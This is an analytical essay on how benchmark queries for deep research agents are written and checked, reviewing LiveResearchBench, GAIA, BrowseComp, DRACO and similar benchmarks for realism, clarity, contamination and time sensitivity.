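# What makes a research query a fair test of a deep research agent

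## What deep research agents do and what a fair test query requires

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans and runs many web searches by itself, then writes a report with citations. Google launched one in late 2024, OpenAI followed in February 2025, and Perplexity and xAI released theirs soon afterwards (Java, Khandelwal et al., *Characterizing Deep Research*, 2025). The vendors recommend these agents for market analyses, literature reviews, due diligence, and personal purchases that require research, such as a car.

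Researchers compare deep research agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests, called benchmark queries, that every agent receives in the same words. The wording of these queries matters. If one agent can write its report from memory, or if two agents reasonably interpret the same query differently, their scores will differ for reasons that have little to do with research.

### From one request to a cited report

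The bare mechanism is simple. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes it with three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. A search returns a short list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. A fetch returns the content of one page. The agent repeats these two actions as often as it needs, and the material it gathers forms an evidence pool D = {d₁, …, dₙ}. It then writes the report

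r = f_θ(q, D),

where q is the user's request and f_θ is the language model with its trained parameters θ. The notation shows where a report's content can come from. Some of it comes from the pages in D. Some comes from θ, that is, from the model's parametric knowledge: what it can state from training, without looking anything up. The request q steers both the search and the writing.

Commercial agents plan before starting this loop. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, lists the steps as plan, search, read, iterate and output. Haas and Basu Mallick explain in *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (2025) that the agent forms search queries, reads the results, works out what is still missing and searches again. OpenAI trained its agent on hard browsing tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*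 (2025), the model learned through this training to plan many steps ahead and to backtrack when necessary. Google estimates that a typical request takes about 80 searches and 250,000 input tokens (word fragments), and that the more thorough version of its agent takes up to 160 searches and 900,000 input tokens. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes.

The sample request in Google's documentation is "Research the history of Google TPUs" (TPUs are the company's own AI chips). Before its first search, an agent has to decide whether the reader is a chip engineer or an investor, whether to cover rival chips, and whether to write two pages or thirty. A query's specification is what it states about scope, audience and output format, and a query is underspecified if it leaves out something needed to know what the user wants. In Google's product, the user can switch on a review step, read the agent's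 plan and correct it. A benchmark that sends one message and grades the response allows no such correction, so the query has to include everything the agent needs to know about what the user wants.

### One right string or many good reports

The earlier tests of web-browsing agents avoided most of this trouble by accepting only one answer to each question. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions with short answers that a program can check by near-exact match. One is about the enrollment count of a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on a US government website, and the only correct answer is 90. They chose this form because long, open-ended output is hard to grade. Human grading becomes impractical as the output grows, and models are poor judges of models stronger than themselves.

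BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI, takes the same approach further. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers started with a known fact and added constraints until only that fact fitted. They checked that up to five simple searches would not reveal the answer, and they made a question harder if another person could solve it within ten minutes. These questions used to be difficult for agents. Gemini Deep Research scored 59.2% in December 2025, according to Haas and Basu Mallick. In its *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported scores of 91.5% for that model and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5.

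Such scores are stronger evidence of an agent's skill in finding information than of the quality of its reports. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) points out that a BrowseComp answer requires no further derivation once found. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that checking against a verifiable answer does not transfer to the long reports these products deliver, which contain many separate claims.

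For one string to stay correct, the question writers must also keep the answer from changing over time. A GAIA question about ice cream refers to butterfat standards as Wikipedia reported them in 2020, and another about astronauts fixes its facts as of August 2023. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart of BrowseComp, requires every question to have a unique answer that does not change over time. That excludes every time-sensitive query, meaning a query whose good answer depends on when it is asked. Many ordinary questions about prices, laws and products are time-sensitive.

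Report-writing tests can include those questions. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a comprehensive, formal academic report for undergraduates on the evolution of artistic styles from ancient civilizations up to the date of the test. Two good reports on this could discuss different painters in a different order, so string matching can't grade them. Instead, an LLM judge (a language model that grades reports) answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions written for that query, such as whether the report covers Islamic art and whether it analyzes materials and techniques. What counts as good also varies with the reader, so *Towards Personalized Deep Research* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines 50 research tasks with 25 user profiles into 250 queries. When many answers can be good, the fairness of the test depends much more on the query.

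### Four conditions for a fair query

Wang and colleagues' October 2025 preprint gives the most explicit account of what a fair test query requires. It sets four conditions: the query should resemble something users want to know, parametric knowledge alone should not be enough to answer it, competent readers should understand it the same way, and a good answer should require broad search and analysis.

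In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) list only three principles. They leave out breadth, although they still describe every task as requiring extensive search and synthesis. It seems better to keep breadth as a separate condition, because a query can meet the other three and still be trivial. For example, people want to know today's exchange rate between the euro and the dollar, no model can recall it from training, and the question is clear, but a single search answers it.

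A benchmark whose queries resemble nothing that users want can still rank agents, but the ranking may not carry over to the work people give them. BrowseComp raises this concern because its queries are written by starting from an answer and hiding it behind constraints, which hardly anyone does outside a test. But this method can produce realistic queries. Java and colleagues also build some of their tasks backwards from known answers, and one type involves finding a material with certain measured properties, which a scientist might well need to do.

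When parametric knowledge is enough to answer a query, the test measures what the model absorbed in training, and an agent that never opened a page can score as well as one that read fifty. Training contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, makes this problem worse with each new generation of models. Wang and colleagues expect time-sensitive queries to resist contamination, because training data cannot contain events that happened after it was collected. This is plausible, but including a date in a query does not guarantee that the answer depends on recent events. Most art history happened long ago, and only one of the six sample checklist questions they print for the art-history query refers to the present. A closed-book run, in which the model answers with its search tools switched off, would show how much of the checklist it can satisfy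 from memory.

An agent can also find a benchmark's questions or answers on the web during the test, which is called search-time contamination. This defeats the purpose of the query even when the model had seen neither before the test. Mialon and colleagues relied on GAIA's answers not appearing in plain text on the web. Little more than a year later, OpenAI found that the answers had leaked widely online, and blocked several websites before testing its agent.

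A vague query can also make the scoring unfair. If one agent reads it as a request for a technical survey and another as a request for a short introduction, both may do the job well, but the checklist will favor the one whose guess matches the benchmark writers' own. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of DeepResearch Bench, an earlier set of 100 open-ended questions that often lack an audience, a format or a clear scope. They argue that these omissions allow several interpretations, even across runs of the same model, though they offer this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result. *DRBench* (2025) reprints an ambiguous sample query from *DeepResearchGym* (2025): "Is the COVID vaccine dangerous". An agent has to choose which vaccine, for whom, and compared with what.

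A sensible reading of the condition is that a query should state whatever would change the content of a good answer, and may leave out the rest. In their guide for annotators, Wang and colleagues fault the question "How has LLM technology evolved and what are the current trends?" because it has no time limits, no defined subject and no evident reader. They approve a query on the US electric vehicle market in 2025 that never mentions an audience, because an investor, a policymaker and a member of the public could all use essentially the same data.

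Lastly, a query that needs little search or analysis tests lookup rather than research. How much work a query needs depends partly on what is already on the web, so a benchmark query can become easy even if its wording stays the same. Java and colleagues give the example of a list of all Oscar-winning films adapted from books by women. Compiling it looks like real research, but it becomes lookup once somebody publishes a page with that list.

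### A rival definition: breadth of search instead of the report

Java and colleagues consider this last condition the most important. They define deep research by its high "fan-out over concepts", meaning that a search has to cover many separate things, and they treat the long report at the end as incidental.

Their formal definition starts from a collection of documents C and an ideal human expert who does not already know the answer. A query q is a deep research query if it meets two requirements:

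- **Search intensity:** answering q means processing a large number of information units, each about the size of a paragraph. A typical threshold is 20 units, found through at least 10 searches.
- **Reasoning intensity:** finding the units, processing them or combining them takes non-trivial reasoning. As a rough measure, the expert would need more than ten minutes.

A query for the list of papers accepted at a given conference doesn't test reasoning, because the agent only has to copy the list. A query for the properties of the material used in one named paper doesn't test search, because the agent is told which paper to read. A query for Oscar-winning films that are based on books by women and run between 80 and 95 minutes tests both, as long as no single page already has the list.

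The correct output, on this view, is a list of claims A, each with sub-claims that support it, such as the paper in which a material's properties appear. Precision, the share of the output that is right, is

Prec(A) = (1/|A|) · Σᵢ wᵢ · s(Aᵢ) · Prec(Aᵢ),

where s(Aᵢ) is 1 if claim i agrees with the correct answer and 0 otherwise, Prec(Aᵢ) is the share of its sub-claims that are right, and wᵢ is an optional weight. Suppose an agent names four materials of equal weight. Two are right with all their support, one is right with half of its support, and one is wrong. Precision is then (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625. A right answer with no valid support earns nothing, which is a guard against memorized answers. Recall works the same way but divides by the number of claims in the correct list. On LiveDRBench, the set of 100 tasks that Java and colleagues built on this basis, the best system, OpenAI's,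 reached 0.55 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Characterizing Deep Research* adds that the systems covered only about half of the necessary searches.

This approach is appealing because it is objective, as nobody has to judge style or layout. But its boundary for what counts as deep research is rather vague. Java and colleagues count GAIA as deep research, even though its easiest questions fall short of their own thresholds, taking a person about six minutes and at most five steps. They concede that any such measure is subjective.

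A more serious objection is that a list of claims leaves out part of what users want. In the survey behind LiveResearchBench, people expected a report whose content, format and presentation suited its audience. The test results also support the objection. Among the 17 systems that Wang and colleagues compared, Grok-4 Heavy Deep Research covered the largest share of checklist items (89.3%), but barely beat an open-source agent when judges compared depth of analysis. Gathering material and analyzing it appear to be separate abilities. Java and colleagues could reply that the writing should be tested separately, because scoring it together with the claims makes the results harder to interpret.

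How much a query must state depends on which of these views one takes. Either way, it must state the scope, because the scope determines which claims belong in the correct answer. It needs to state the audience and format only if the graders score the report itself.

### Where the conditions conflict

Real users often write vague requests, more like Google's one-line sample than the art-history query. A benchmark that fills in the missing details will contain queries that few people would type. Such queries also can't test whether an agent catches the unstated intention behind a request, which the people Wang and colleagues surveyed said they value. But when a query is left vague, graders have no firm basis for judging one agent's guess better than another's. Experiments can measure how much vagueness changes what agents write.

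Requiring current information also makes a test harder to repeat, because the web changes between runs. *ScholarGym* (2026) reports concern over a "reproducibility gap", in which drifting web content hides whether an agent has improved, and notes that many failures come from blocked pages and timeouts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats correctness on GAIA as varying randomly between runs, even though its answers are fixed, partly because the agents retrieve live results. One response is to have agents search a frozen corpus, a stored collection of pages such as the one *DeepResearchGym* provides, instead of the live web. Every agent then sees the same pages, but those pages stop at the date of storage, and newer models may well have trained on them.

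## What people ask research agents: surveys and usage logs

To write realistic queries, benchmark writers have to know what people want from deep research agents. They can survey people or study logs of what people have typed. Survey respondents have time to think of a question worth asking, while logs also contain hasty, half-formed requests that people wouldn't mention in a survey. Wang and colleagues began their work on LiveResearchBench with a survey.

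### What people say they would ask

The online survey had two questions: what respondents would ask a deep research agent, and which aspects of the response matter most. Of the respondents, 49% were general users, 27% were enterprise professionals in fields such as sales, marketing, law and software engineering, and 24% were researchers, from PhD students to professors.

Wang and colleagues sorted the proposed questions by type of task, and three types made up 64% of them. These were topic understanding (24.5%), wide information search (22.8%), which means collecting the same details about many items, and top rankings (16.7%), such as a list of the best gaming monitors on sale. The other types were market analysis (8.2%), technical support (6.5%), decision support (5.2%), policy and regulation (4.8%), literature review (4.3%), topic exploration (3.5%), pros and cons (2.0%) and competitive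 analysis (1.5%). Wang and colleagues say there are ten categories but list eleven, and it isn't obvious how understanding a topic differs from exploring it.

Vendors recommend research agents for market analyses and literature reviews, among other uses, but together these account for only one question in eight. Literature reviews are especially rare given that almost a quarter of the respondents were researchers. Even if all the literature reviews came from researchers, and everyone proposed about the same number of questions, fewer than one in five of the researchers' questions would have asked for one.

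Wang and colleagues drew three conclusions from the answers. Many of the proposed questions have several parts and need a live search. People value a response that addresses the intention behind a request as well as its literal wording. They also expect a report's content, format and style to suit its audience.

The October 2025 preprint does not report how many people responded, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If people proposed 200 questions, the standard error of a share near 24% would be √(0.24 × 0.76 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, and the order of the two largest categories could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1 point.

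Wang and colleagues also give no figure for time-sensitive requests, saying only that tasks requiring real-time search are "a large share" of what users ask. The categories allow a rough estimate. Rankings, market analyses, policy questions and competitive analyses usually depend on current information, and they add up to 31.2%. The two largest categories could include both time-sensitive requests and others, since a person may want to understand this month's tariffs or the French Revolution. The true share could therefore be well above a third, but category names are weak evidence for any exact number.

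### What the logs contain

Usage logs record real queries, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say they would ask. For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 96,147 queries that people had sent to a chatbot with web search. They defined a deep research task as one that requires several rounds of searching, some analysis and a high-quality report. A language model picked out the 44,019 queries (46%) that fit this definition and sorted them into 22 topics. Du and colleagues then set the number of benchmark tasks for each topic in proportion to its share of the selected queries.

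The 46% figure seems high for an ordinary chatbot. It depends on how one model applied a broad definition, and people who want a quick chatbot reply may not want to wait twenty minutes for a report. The topic mix is probably more reliable than the total, but it doesn't show how many queries needed current information.

These logs did not influence the wording of the benchmark queries. People with a PhD or more than five years of experience in their field proposed the 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and Du and colleagues screened them for clarity. Wang and colleagues complain that the queries are often underspecified. Those omissions show that experts trying to write a good research task can be vague too, not only careless users.

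Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analyzed a far larger log of 14.44 million search requests that agents sent between June and December 2025 to DeepResearchGym, the search service with a frozen corpus. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, or runs of related searches with no gap of more than ten minutes. Nearly half of the sessions had only one search. A language model labeled the purpose of each session in a sample of those with two to ten searches. It labeled 88.64% as finding facts, 7.41% as reasoning, such as comparison or analysis, and 3.96% as finding instructions.

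The log contains what the agents typed into a search engine but not the original requests, so we can't conclude from it that almost nine in ten people ask research agents for facts. An agent writing one comparison of heat pumps might search for prices, noise levels and subsidies, and each search would look like a factual question. When agents went from one search to the next, the second was also nearly the same as the first 32% of the time, so there were far fewer different needs than searches.

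The agents' vocabulary may not come from users either. Ning and colleagues took the terms that were new in each search and calculated how many of them the agent could have picked up from pages it had already retrieved:

share = |new terms ∩ terms in earlier pages| / |new terms|.

Suppose an agent searches for "Napoleon campaigns" and then for "Napoleon Italy 1796". If the earlier pages contained "Italy" but not "1796", they contained half of the new terms. The average across the log was 54%. As Ning and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the agents copied the terms from the pages. But it makes the log a poor record of how people phrase their requests.

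It is also unclear whose needs the log reflects. The 14.44 million requests came from 558 internet addresses, an average of almost 26,000 each, which suggests automated experiments more than people with questions. Ning and colleagues checked whether the traffic came from benchmark runs. In a sample of one million searches, fewer than 0.4% closely resembled a question from GAIA or three other benchmarks. However, an agent working on a benchmark question breaks it into smaller searches that may look nothing like the original, so this check could miss much of the benchmark traffic. The log would also be a poor source for counting time-sensitive requests, because anyone who needs today's prices or laws has little reason to search a frozen corpus.

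### What a first query leaves out

A much smaller log gives more direct evidence on the wording problem, because it includes both a user's first query and a later version. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science who used DR Tulu, an open-source deep research agent, for two weeks. Wen and colleagues selected the conversations in which the researcher reworded the query after receiving an answer, and compared the first query with the last. In 176 of the 203 pairs (87%), the last query contained information that the first did not.

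Two investigators independently read each pair, described what the researcher had added, and then agreed on three categories. In 45% of the 176 pairs, the first query lacked scope, such as a time period, place or population. In 37% it lacked terminology, meaning a precise technical term or name. In 33% it lacked preferences, such as criteria for a comparison or the format of the answer. The three categories together cover 94% of the pairs, and 21% of the pairs fall into more than one.

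Wen and colleagues looked only at conversations in which somebody had rewritten a query, so the 87% is not the share of all research requests that are underspecified. People who were happy with the first answer had no reason to rewrite their query. With only three participants, one person's habits could also shift the percentages a lot. The ranking of the categories is still useful to benchmark writers because scope, the detail most often missing, determines which facts belong in a report.

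Audience is not a separate category here, perhaps because the three researchers were asking for themselves and saw no need to describe themselves. A benchmark query may specify an audience, such as "for undergraduate students", that a person asking for personal use might never think to include.

It is less clear that the researchers knew this information and left it out. Wen and colleagues note that people may not yet understand what they need, or may lack the knowledge to express it. Someone new to a field might learn the right technical term from the agent's first report and use it in the next query, in which case the first query was as complete as they could make it. An expert who writes that term into a benchmark query has done part of the research before the agent starts. Wen and colleagues later ran an experiment that removed the same three kinds of information from benchmark queries.

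### Turning needs into benchmark tasks

Three benchmarks from 2026 start from everyday needs, but none consists of requests that people typed for their own purposes. For *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 203 tasks in Chinese and English from requests that they hired crowd workers to write, drawn from daily life and office work. But they list these as real-user queries when they compare the benchmark with others.

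*DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 tasks that experts wrote based on trending posts and the comments under them. The posts come from Chinese platforms such as Weibo and Zhihu as well as Western ones such as Reddit and Facebook, partly because Han, Liu and colleagues consider LiveResearchBench too centered on the United States. One example, a believable question during admissions season, is which Chinese universities are in the top 100 of the 2026 QS ranking and what their strengths and weaknesses are. But trending posts are evidence of what people discuss in public, and people may well ask an agent about different matters in private, such as an illness or a debt.

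*MiroEval* (2026), from the AI developer MiroMind, has 100 tasks. Language models wrote 65 of them as new queries, based on patterns in what people had asked MiroMind's own agent during internal testing. For the other 35, a model started from recent headlines and generated 180 candidate queries, each for a specific persona such as an investor or a graduate student. MiroMind ran a live search for each candidate and dropped those with too few results, leaving 152. A model then judged which of these needed outside sources, which left 96. Finally, a model tried to answer these from memory. MiroMind discarded the queries it answered well and selected the 35 from the remaining 50.

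All three teams changed the needs they started with. The crowd workers' requests for LifeSearch often combined research with other work, such as creating a file or an interactive chart, and a model removed the other work. People apparently don't separate research from what they want to do with it. Experts then divided each request into two to four subtasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods, and added demands that test a particular skill, such as resolving a conflict between sources. MiroMind's models rewrote the user-derived queries at three levels of difficulty, and the hardest ones contain contradictions or false premises for the agent to detect.

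This complicates MiroMind's finding that the user-derived queries were consistently harder for agents than the generated ones. MiroMind deliberately built difficulty into the user-derived queries, so the rewriting could explain the gap just as well as real needs being harder than invented ones. The systems ranked in much the same order on both sets, which suggests that the source of a query matters less for comparing agents than for judging how good they are.

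### How the tasks stay current

*DailyReport* and *MiroEval* both stay current by replacing their tasks. Han and colleagues can update *DailyReport* by writing new tasks from new trending topics. MiroMind can generate queries from new headlines at any time, but it needs new user queries to refresh the rest of *MiroEval*. New tasks make it less likely that the questions were in a model's training data. They also make it harder to compare results over time, because a higher score on the new edition could mean that the agent is better or that the questions are easier.

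A question can be topical without being time-sensitive. The 2026 QS ranking was news when Han and colleagues used it, but it will contain the same universities in 2030. Models trained on pages about that ranking may be able to answer much of the question from parametric knowledge. A question about "the latest QS ranking" would stay time-sensitive, but graders would have to update their criteria every year as the answer changed.

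Wang, Jin and colleagues fix the dates instead. They allow time-sensitive searches, but drop any request that presupposes a recent event without naming it. For example, if someone asked how "the announcement" affects their savings, a friend might understand them that week, but a month later nobody could grade the response. The experts also wrote dates, values and tolerances into the grading criteria, so that the LLM judge can check a report without browsing the web. This makes grading more repeatable, but excludes some of the most topical requests. Fixing the dates also tests whether agents keep to the requested time window, which matters for current questions. Using evidence from outside that window was a common failure.

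### What agents scored on these tasks

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 12 agents on LifeSearch, meeting 63.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance. On DailyReport, GPT 5.4 with web search led 17 systems with a user-preference score of 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 means a report meets the main needs with only minor flaws. MiroMind's own MiroThinker-H1 came first among 13 systems on MiroEval, with 77.5 on text-only tasks and 74.5 on those with attachments such as images or spreadsheets.

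The scores aren't comparable across benchmarks, since each has its own tasks and scale. The breakdown on DailyReport is more informative about query design. All 17 systems scored 0.92 to 0.99 for following instructions, but only 0.61 to 0.84 for factual accuracy. Han and colleagues required their experts to avoid ambiguous phrasing. When queries are this clear, agents rarely misunderstand what the user wants, and most of the differences between them come from the quality of the research. That is a good argument for clear queries, but it also means we learn little from the benchmark about how well agents handle unclear ones.

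### Realism against clarity

Perplexity sells a deep research agent, so it has usage logs that most benchmark writers lack. For *DRACO* (2026), its researchers sampled 1,000 difficult requests from the tens of millions that users had sent to the agent. They counted a request as difficult if the user had reacted badly to the agent's previous response. A language model then removed personal details and reduced ambiguity, and no human analyst saw the originals. Next, a model added a professional role for the user, an output format and preferred sources where appropriate. It also widened the scope with longer periods, more countries or more things to compare. After filtering, 100 tasks remained.

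After the first cleaning, one request was little more than a list of search terms: the market size for industrial automation, robot adoption, government initiatives, project wins by major companies, and implications for a sales rep. The final version is about Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025. Among other things, it asks for three practical implications for a sales rep and for contracts that Siemens and ABB won in two named development projects. Another request, a short comparison of three cameras, became one from a professional photographer in New York who is giving up a Canon EOS R5 for commercial fashion work. The model made up these added details unless the first cleaning had removed them.

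Such rewriting should make it easier for experts to agree on what counts as a good report. They could argue for a long time about a report on "major players project wins", but should be able to agree about one on Siemens contracts in Saudi Arabia. Some users also write detailed requests themselves. Perplexity's researchers found that requests with more context and a well-defined scope tended to turn out well, and used that finding to choose which details to add. Rewriting also helps with privacy, since a company can't simply publish what its customers typed.

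The sample consists of requests that left people dissatisfied, and some of them may have gone wrong because they were vague and the agent guessed badly what the user meant. With the missing details added, these requests test the agent's research but no longer its ability to interpret a vague query. Perplexity's researchers acknowledge that their method risks "over-specifying tasks and dampening the natural variability of user queries".

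Surveys and logs can therefore support claims about subjects and types of task, because rewriting a query leaves these mostly unchanged. If a quarter of the questions in a survey are about understanding a topic, a benchmark can include the same proportion. But a rewritten query is still not what a user typed. Good results on the Saudi Arabian query are evidence that an agent can research that market, but only weak evidence that it would have helped the person who typed the original search terms, who may have been interested in another country.

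The difference also affects what counts as a mistake. Wang, Jin and colleagues list premature clarification as a common failure on LifeSearch, meaning the agent asked a question when it should have kept working. That is a reasonable criticism when experts have already filled in the details and nobody is there to reply. But a question about the time period or the population might have been the most helpful response to many of the first queries in Wen and colleagues' logs.

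In those logs, the last query in a conversation tends to be more specific than the first, and the user typed both. As a compromise, a benchmark could use these final queries, with the user's permission, instead of having an expert or a model guess the missing details. The queries would still need editing, because someone who has just read a report may refer to things in it that a new reader couldn't know. They would also represent what people ask after some research, which may differ from what they wanted when they began.

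## How LiveResearchBench writes and checks its queries

Wang and colleagues used two research agents to find details missing from LiveResearchBench's draft queries, then had experts fill them in. The full process has 11 steps, six for construction and five for verification. The 100 queries and their checklists took more than 1,500 hours of human work, or about 15 hours per query.

### From a survey to a checklist

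In the first stage, Wang and colleagues conducted interviews and the survey of what people would ask a research agent. In the second, they used the responses to decide the mix of subjects and task types. The benchmark's ten categories include topic exploration but not topic understanding, the largest category in the survey, so they may have merged the two.

In the third stage, experts from companies and universities drafted questions to fit this mix. One draft was about the size of the enterprise AI services market in 2024–2025 and what was driving adoption.

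Wang and colleagues then gave the drafts to OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and Google's Gemini Deep Research, and prompted both agents for clarification questions. Questions about the enterprise AI draft included whether the user wanted a global view or particular regions, and whether they wanted specific figures for market size in dollars and for growth rates.

In the fifth stage, experts reviewed these questions and rewrote the draft to cover only the US market and to require the market size in dollars and the growth rates. Finally, GPT-5 turned the query into a nine-item checklist, including whether the report gives the market size for both years and whether it focuses on the US.

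The question about regions exposed an ambiguity, since a report on the world market and one on the US market would have few figures in common. But the agents could only notice that the region was missing. An expert had to choose the US, and a different expert might have chosen Europe. The question about figures also added a requirement, because the printed draft does not mention growth rates, but after an agent suggested them, every agent under test had to provide them.

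Other queries also seem to contain answers to clarification questions. One is about the top 20 gaming monitors of 2025, ranked by refresh rate, response time and price per inch of screen. It specifies that the three criteria have equal weight and that there are no requirements for panel technology or size, a detail people rarely include unless asked.

Even this query leaves room for interpretation, because equal weights do not determine a ranking. One agent might rank the monitors on each criterion and add up the ranks, so that the lowest total wins. Another might convert each value x to a score between 0 and 1,

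s = (x − worst) / (best − worst),

and average the three scores, so that the highest average wins. With three invented monitors, the two methods disagree about which is best:

| Monitor | Refresh rate | Response time | Price per inch | Sum of ranks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 Hz | 1 ms | $22 | 5 | 0.93 |
| B | 240 Hz | 0.5 ms | $20 | 4 | 0.72 |
| C | 180 Hz | 5 ms | $40 | 9 | 0 |

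Monitor B wins by ranks and monitor A by scores. Both agents would have followed the instructions, and a user would probably accept either list if the report explained the method. Clarification questions reduce the number of reasonable readings, but they can't be expected to leave only one.

### Five rounds of checking

To verify the dataset, the team first collected the queries and checklists and wrote a guide for annotators. Annotators then independently rated every query and checklist item. A separate group of experts reviewed the ratings and recorded whether they agreed. Next, the team checked a sample of the results for systematic problems. Finally, a third group of experts resolved the remaining conflicts, made final changes and approved the dataset.

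The annotators were professionals at Salesforce, the software company where most of the authors work. They had advanced degrees in fields such as English literature, social science, computer science and finance, and two to six years of annotation experience. They can easily notice that a query doesn't name a country, but may find it harder to judge one that compares interval training with steady exercise by their effects on oxygen uptake, insulin resistance and liver fat. For such subjects, the benchmark depends more on the experts who wrote the drafts.

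The sampling stage had a tolerance of 5%: Wang and colleagues wanted the overall quality to differ from the "true data quality" by no more than that. They do not define true quality or give the size of the sample. The most natural reading is a margin of error. If a share p of the ratings is correct and the team checks n of them, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.9, a margin of 5 percentage points requires a sample of about 138 ratings, which is feasible for a dataset with several hundred checklist items. But on this reading, the tolerance limits the error in the estimate of quality, not the number of bad items. A dataset with a fifth of its ratings wrong could meet the tolerance if about a fifth of the sampled ratings were also found to be wrong.

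A more important gap is that none of the five stages measures whether people interpret a query the same way. An annotator who finds a query clear may never notice another interpretation. Two annotators could test this by each listing what a good report should contain, without seeing the other's list, and then comparing the two. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison, nor how many queries the annotators rejected. Their statement that the wording ensures consistent interpretation across models therefore describes a design goal, supported by careful editing but not by measurement.

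### The art-history query in parts

The query on the evolution of artistic styles is the one that Wang and colleagues present as their model. It has something to say about scope, audience, format and date, and they print six checklist questions for it:

| Part | What the query specifies | Does a printed checklist question cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: subject | Mainly painting, sculpture and architecture | Yes |
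| Scope: regions | Europe, East Asia (China and Japan), the Islamic world, Indigenous America | Yes |
| Scope: content | Artists, techniques, materials and style for each period and region; political, social, religious and technological influences | Yes, in two questions |
| Audience | Undergraduates, with substantial academic depth | No |
| Format | Formal academic report with citations and references | Yes |
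| Date | From ancient civilizations to the day of the test | Yes |

Most of these details would change the report. Without the subject, an agent could reasonably include music and literature, and without the regions, many agents would probably write a history of European art. The audience affects how much the agent explains, but none of the printed questions is about whether the report suits undergraduates, so an agent that ignored the audience would lose little on coverage.

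Wang and colleagues also print two reports written in response to this query, one by DeerFlow, ByteDance's open-source multi-agent system, and one by DeerFlow+, their own improved version of it. Both reports address all four regions, although the DeerFlow+ section on the Indigenous Americas contains only a note that there was no information.

The format varies much more. The original DeerFlow wrote bullet points and small tables of art movements. DeerFlow+ wrote a "dossier" with coded labels for trade routes and dynasties and a section on data quality, which an undergraduate would hardly expect in a formal academic report. The date did not have the intended effect either, since the DeerFlow+ report includes a note that it lacks contemporary material. Two reports from related systems are only anecdotal evidence, but they suggest that listing regions constrains agents more than naming a genre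 does.

One of the six questions may be nearly impossible to satisfy, because it requires major artists for each period and region, and judges may give credit only if nothing is missing. The original DeerFlow report names no Egyptian artists, and a better report could add only a few, since most are anonymous. The question comes close to demanding complete coverage of "all" or "every" entity, which Wang and colleagues warn annotators against in their guide.

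### Which details a query can leave out

The annotators judged each query by five criteria. A query should be answerable through web search and analysis, clear, and complete. The other two criteria, format and audience, apply only "when appropriate".

Wang and colleagues rate the question about how LLM technology has evolved as inappropriate or needing modification. "LLM technology" could mean the design of the models, the chips they run on or the products built with them. A history that starts in 2017 would also differ greatly from one that starts with ChatGPT. Researchers would want technical detail that most other readers couldn't follow. An expert could fix the query by asking, for example, how the cost of training open-weight models has changed since 2023, and specifying that the answer is for a company deciding whether to train its own.

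The guide's example of a good query covers the size, growth and segments of the US electric vehicle market in 2025, what drives the market and holds it back, and how Tesla, BYD, Volkswagen's ID series and the Ford Mustang Mach-E compare. It passes without naming an audience because different readers could use much the same data.

Both verdicts follow the rule that a query should specify a detail only where it would change the report. An annotator can apply this rule by imagining two different users and considering whether they need different facts. An investor and a policymaker both need the number of electric cars sold, although the policymaker may want more on incentives. A machine-learning researcher and a retiree asking about LLMs need almost entirely different reports.

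Wang and colleagues seem to follow this rule loosely. All nine of the further queries they print as examples define their scope in detail, and four prescribe a format at some length, such as six arguments for and six against social media. Only two describe the person asking: an information-security worker responsible for disclosing incidents, and the creator of a photo-editing tool. The exercise query doesn't name a reader, though by the guide's reasoning it probably should have, because a doctor and a busy 45-year-old would want quite different reports.

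The approved electric vehicle query is also ambiguous. It begins with the US market but then requires comparing the four brands "across major regions", which could mean regions of the US or of the world. BYD sold no passenger cars in the US in 2025, which favors the second reading. A checklist item on Wang and colleagues' project page confirms that reading by giving North America, Europe and Asia as examples, so an agent that compared California with Texas would fail the item.

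The project page has a longer version of the query, which also requires clear sections, tables or charts, and cited data, but still doesn't specify an audience. None of the eight checklist items covers the tables or charts, so part of the requested format again goes unchecked. Two of the items also overlap. One requires a comparison of market share, production capacity and pricing, and the other requires the same comparison across regions. A report with no figures for production capacity would fail both and lose a quarter of its coverage score on this query.

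The guide helps annotators avoid such problems by warning against redundant items and "scope creep". An item is redundant if, for example, it checks whether the report mentions Tesla when another item already covers all four brands. Scope creep occurs when an item tests something the query never specified. Avoiding it is especially important for fairness, because otherwise an agent could lose points for failing to guess what the checklist's author had in mind.

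### Dates that move with the test

Wang and colleagues kept queries current by writing placeholders into them instead of dates. The dataset page lists the substitutions for a test on November 12, 2025: {{current_year}} becomes 2025, {{last_year}} becomes 2024, and {{date}} or {{current_date}} becomes the full date. A year later, {{current_year}} would become 2026.

The checklists contain placeholders too. One item for the electric vehicle query requires the report to provide US data for {{current_year}}. If the year were updated only in the query, an agent that wrote about the year it was given would fail this item. Such mismatches happen easily. In the annotators' guide, Wang and colleagues praise the 2025 version of this query for its concrete time frame but give that time frame as 2024.

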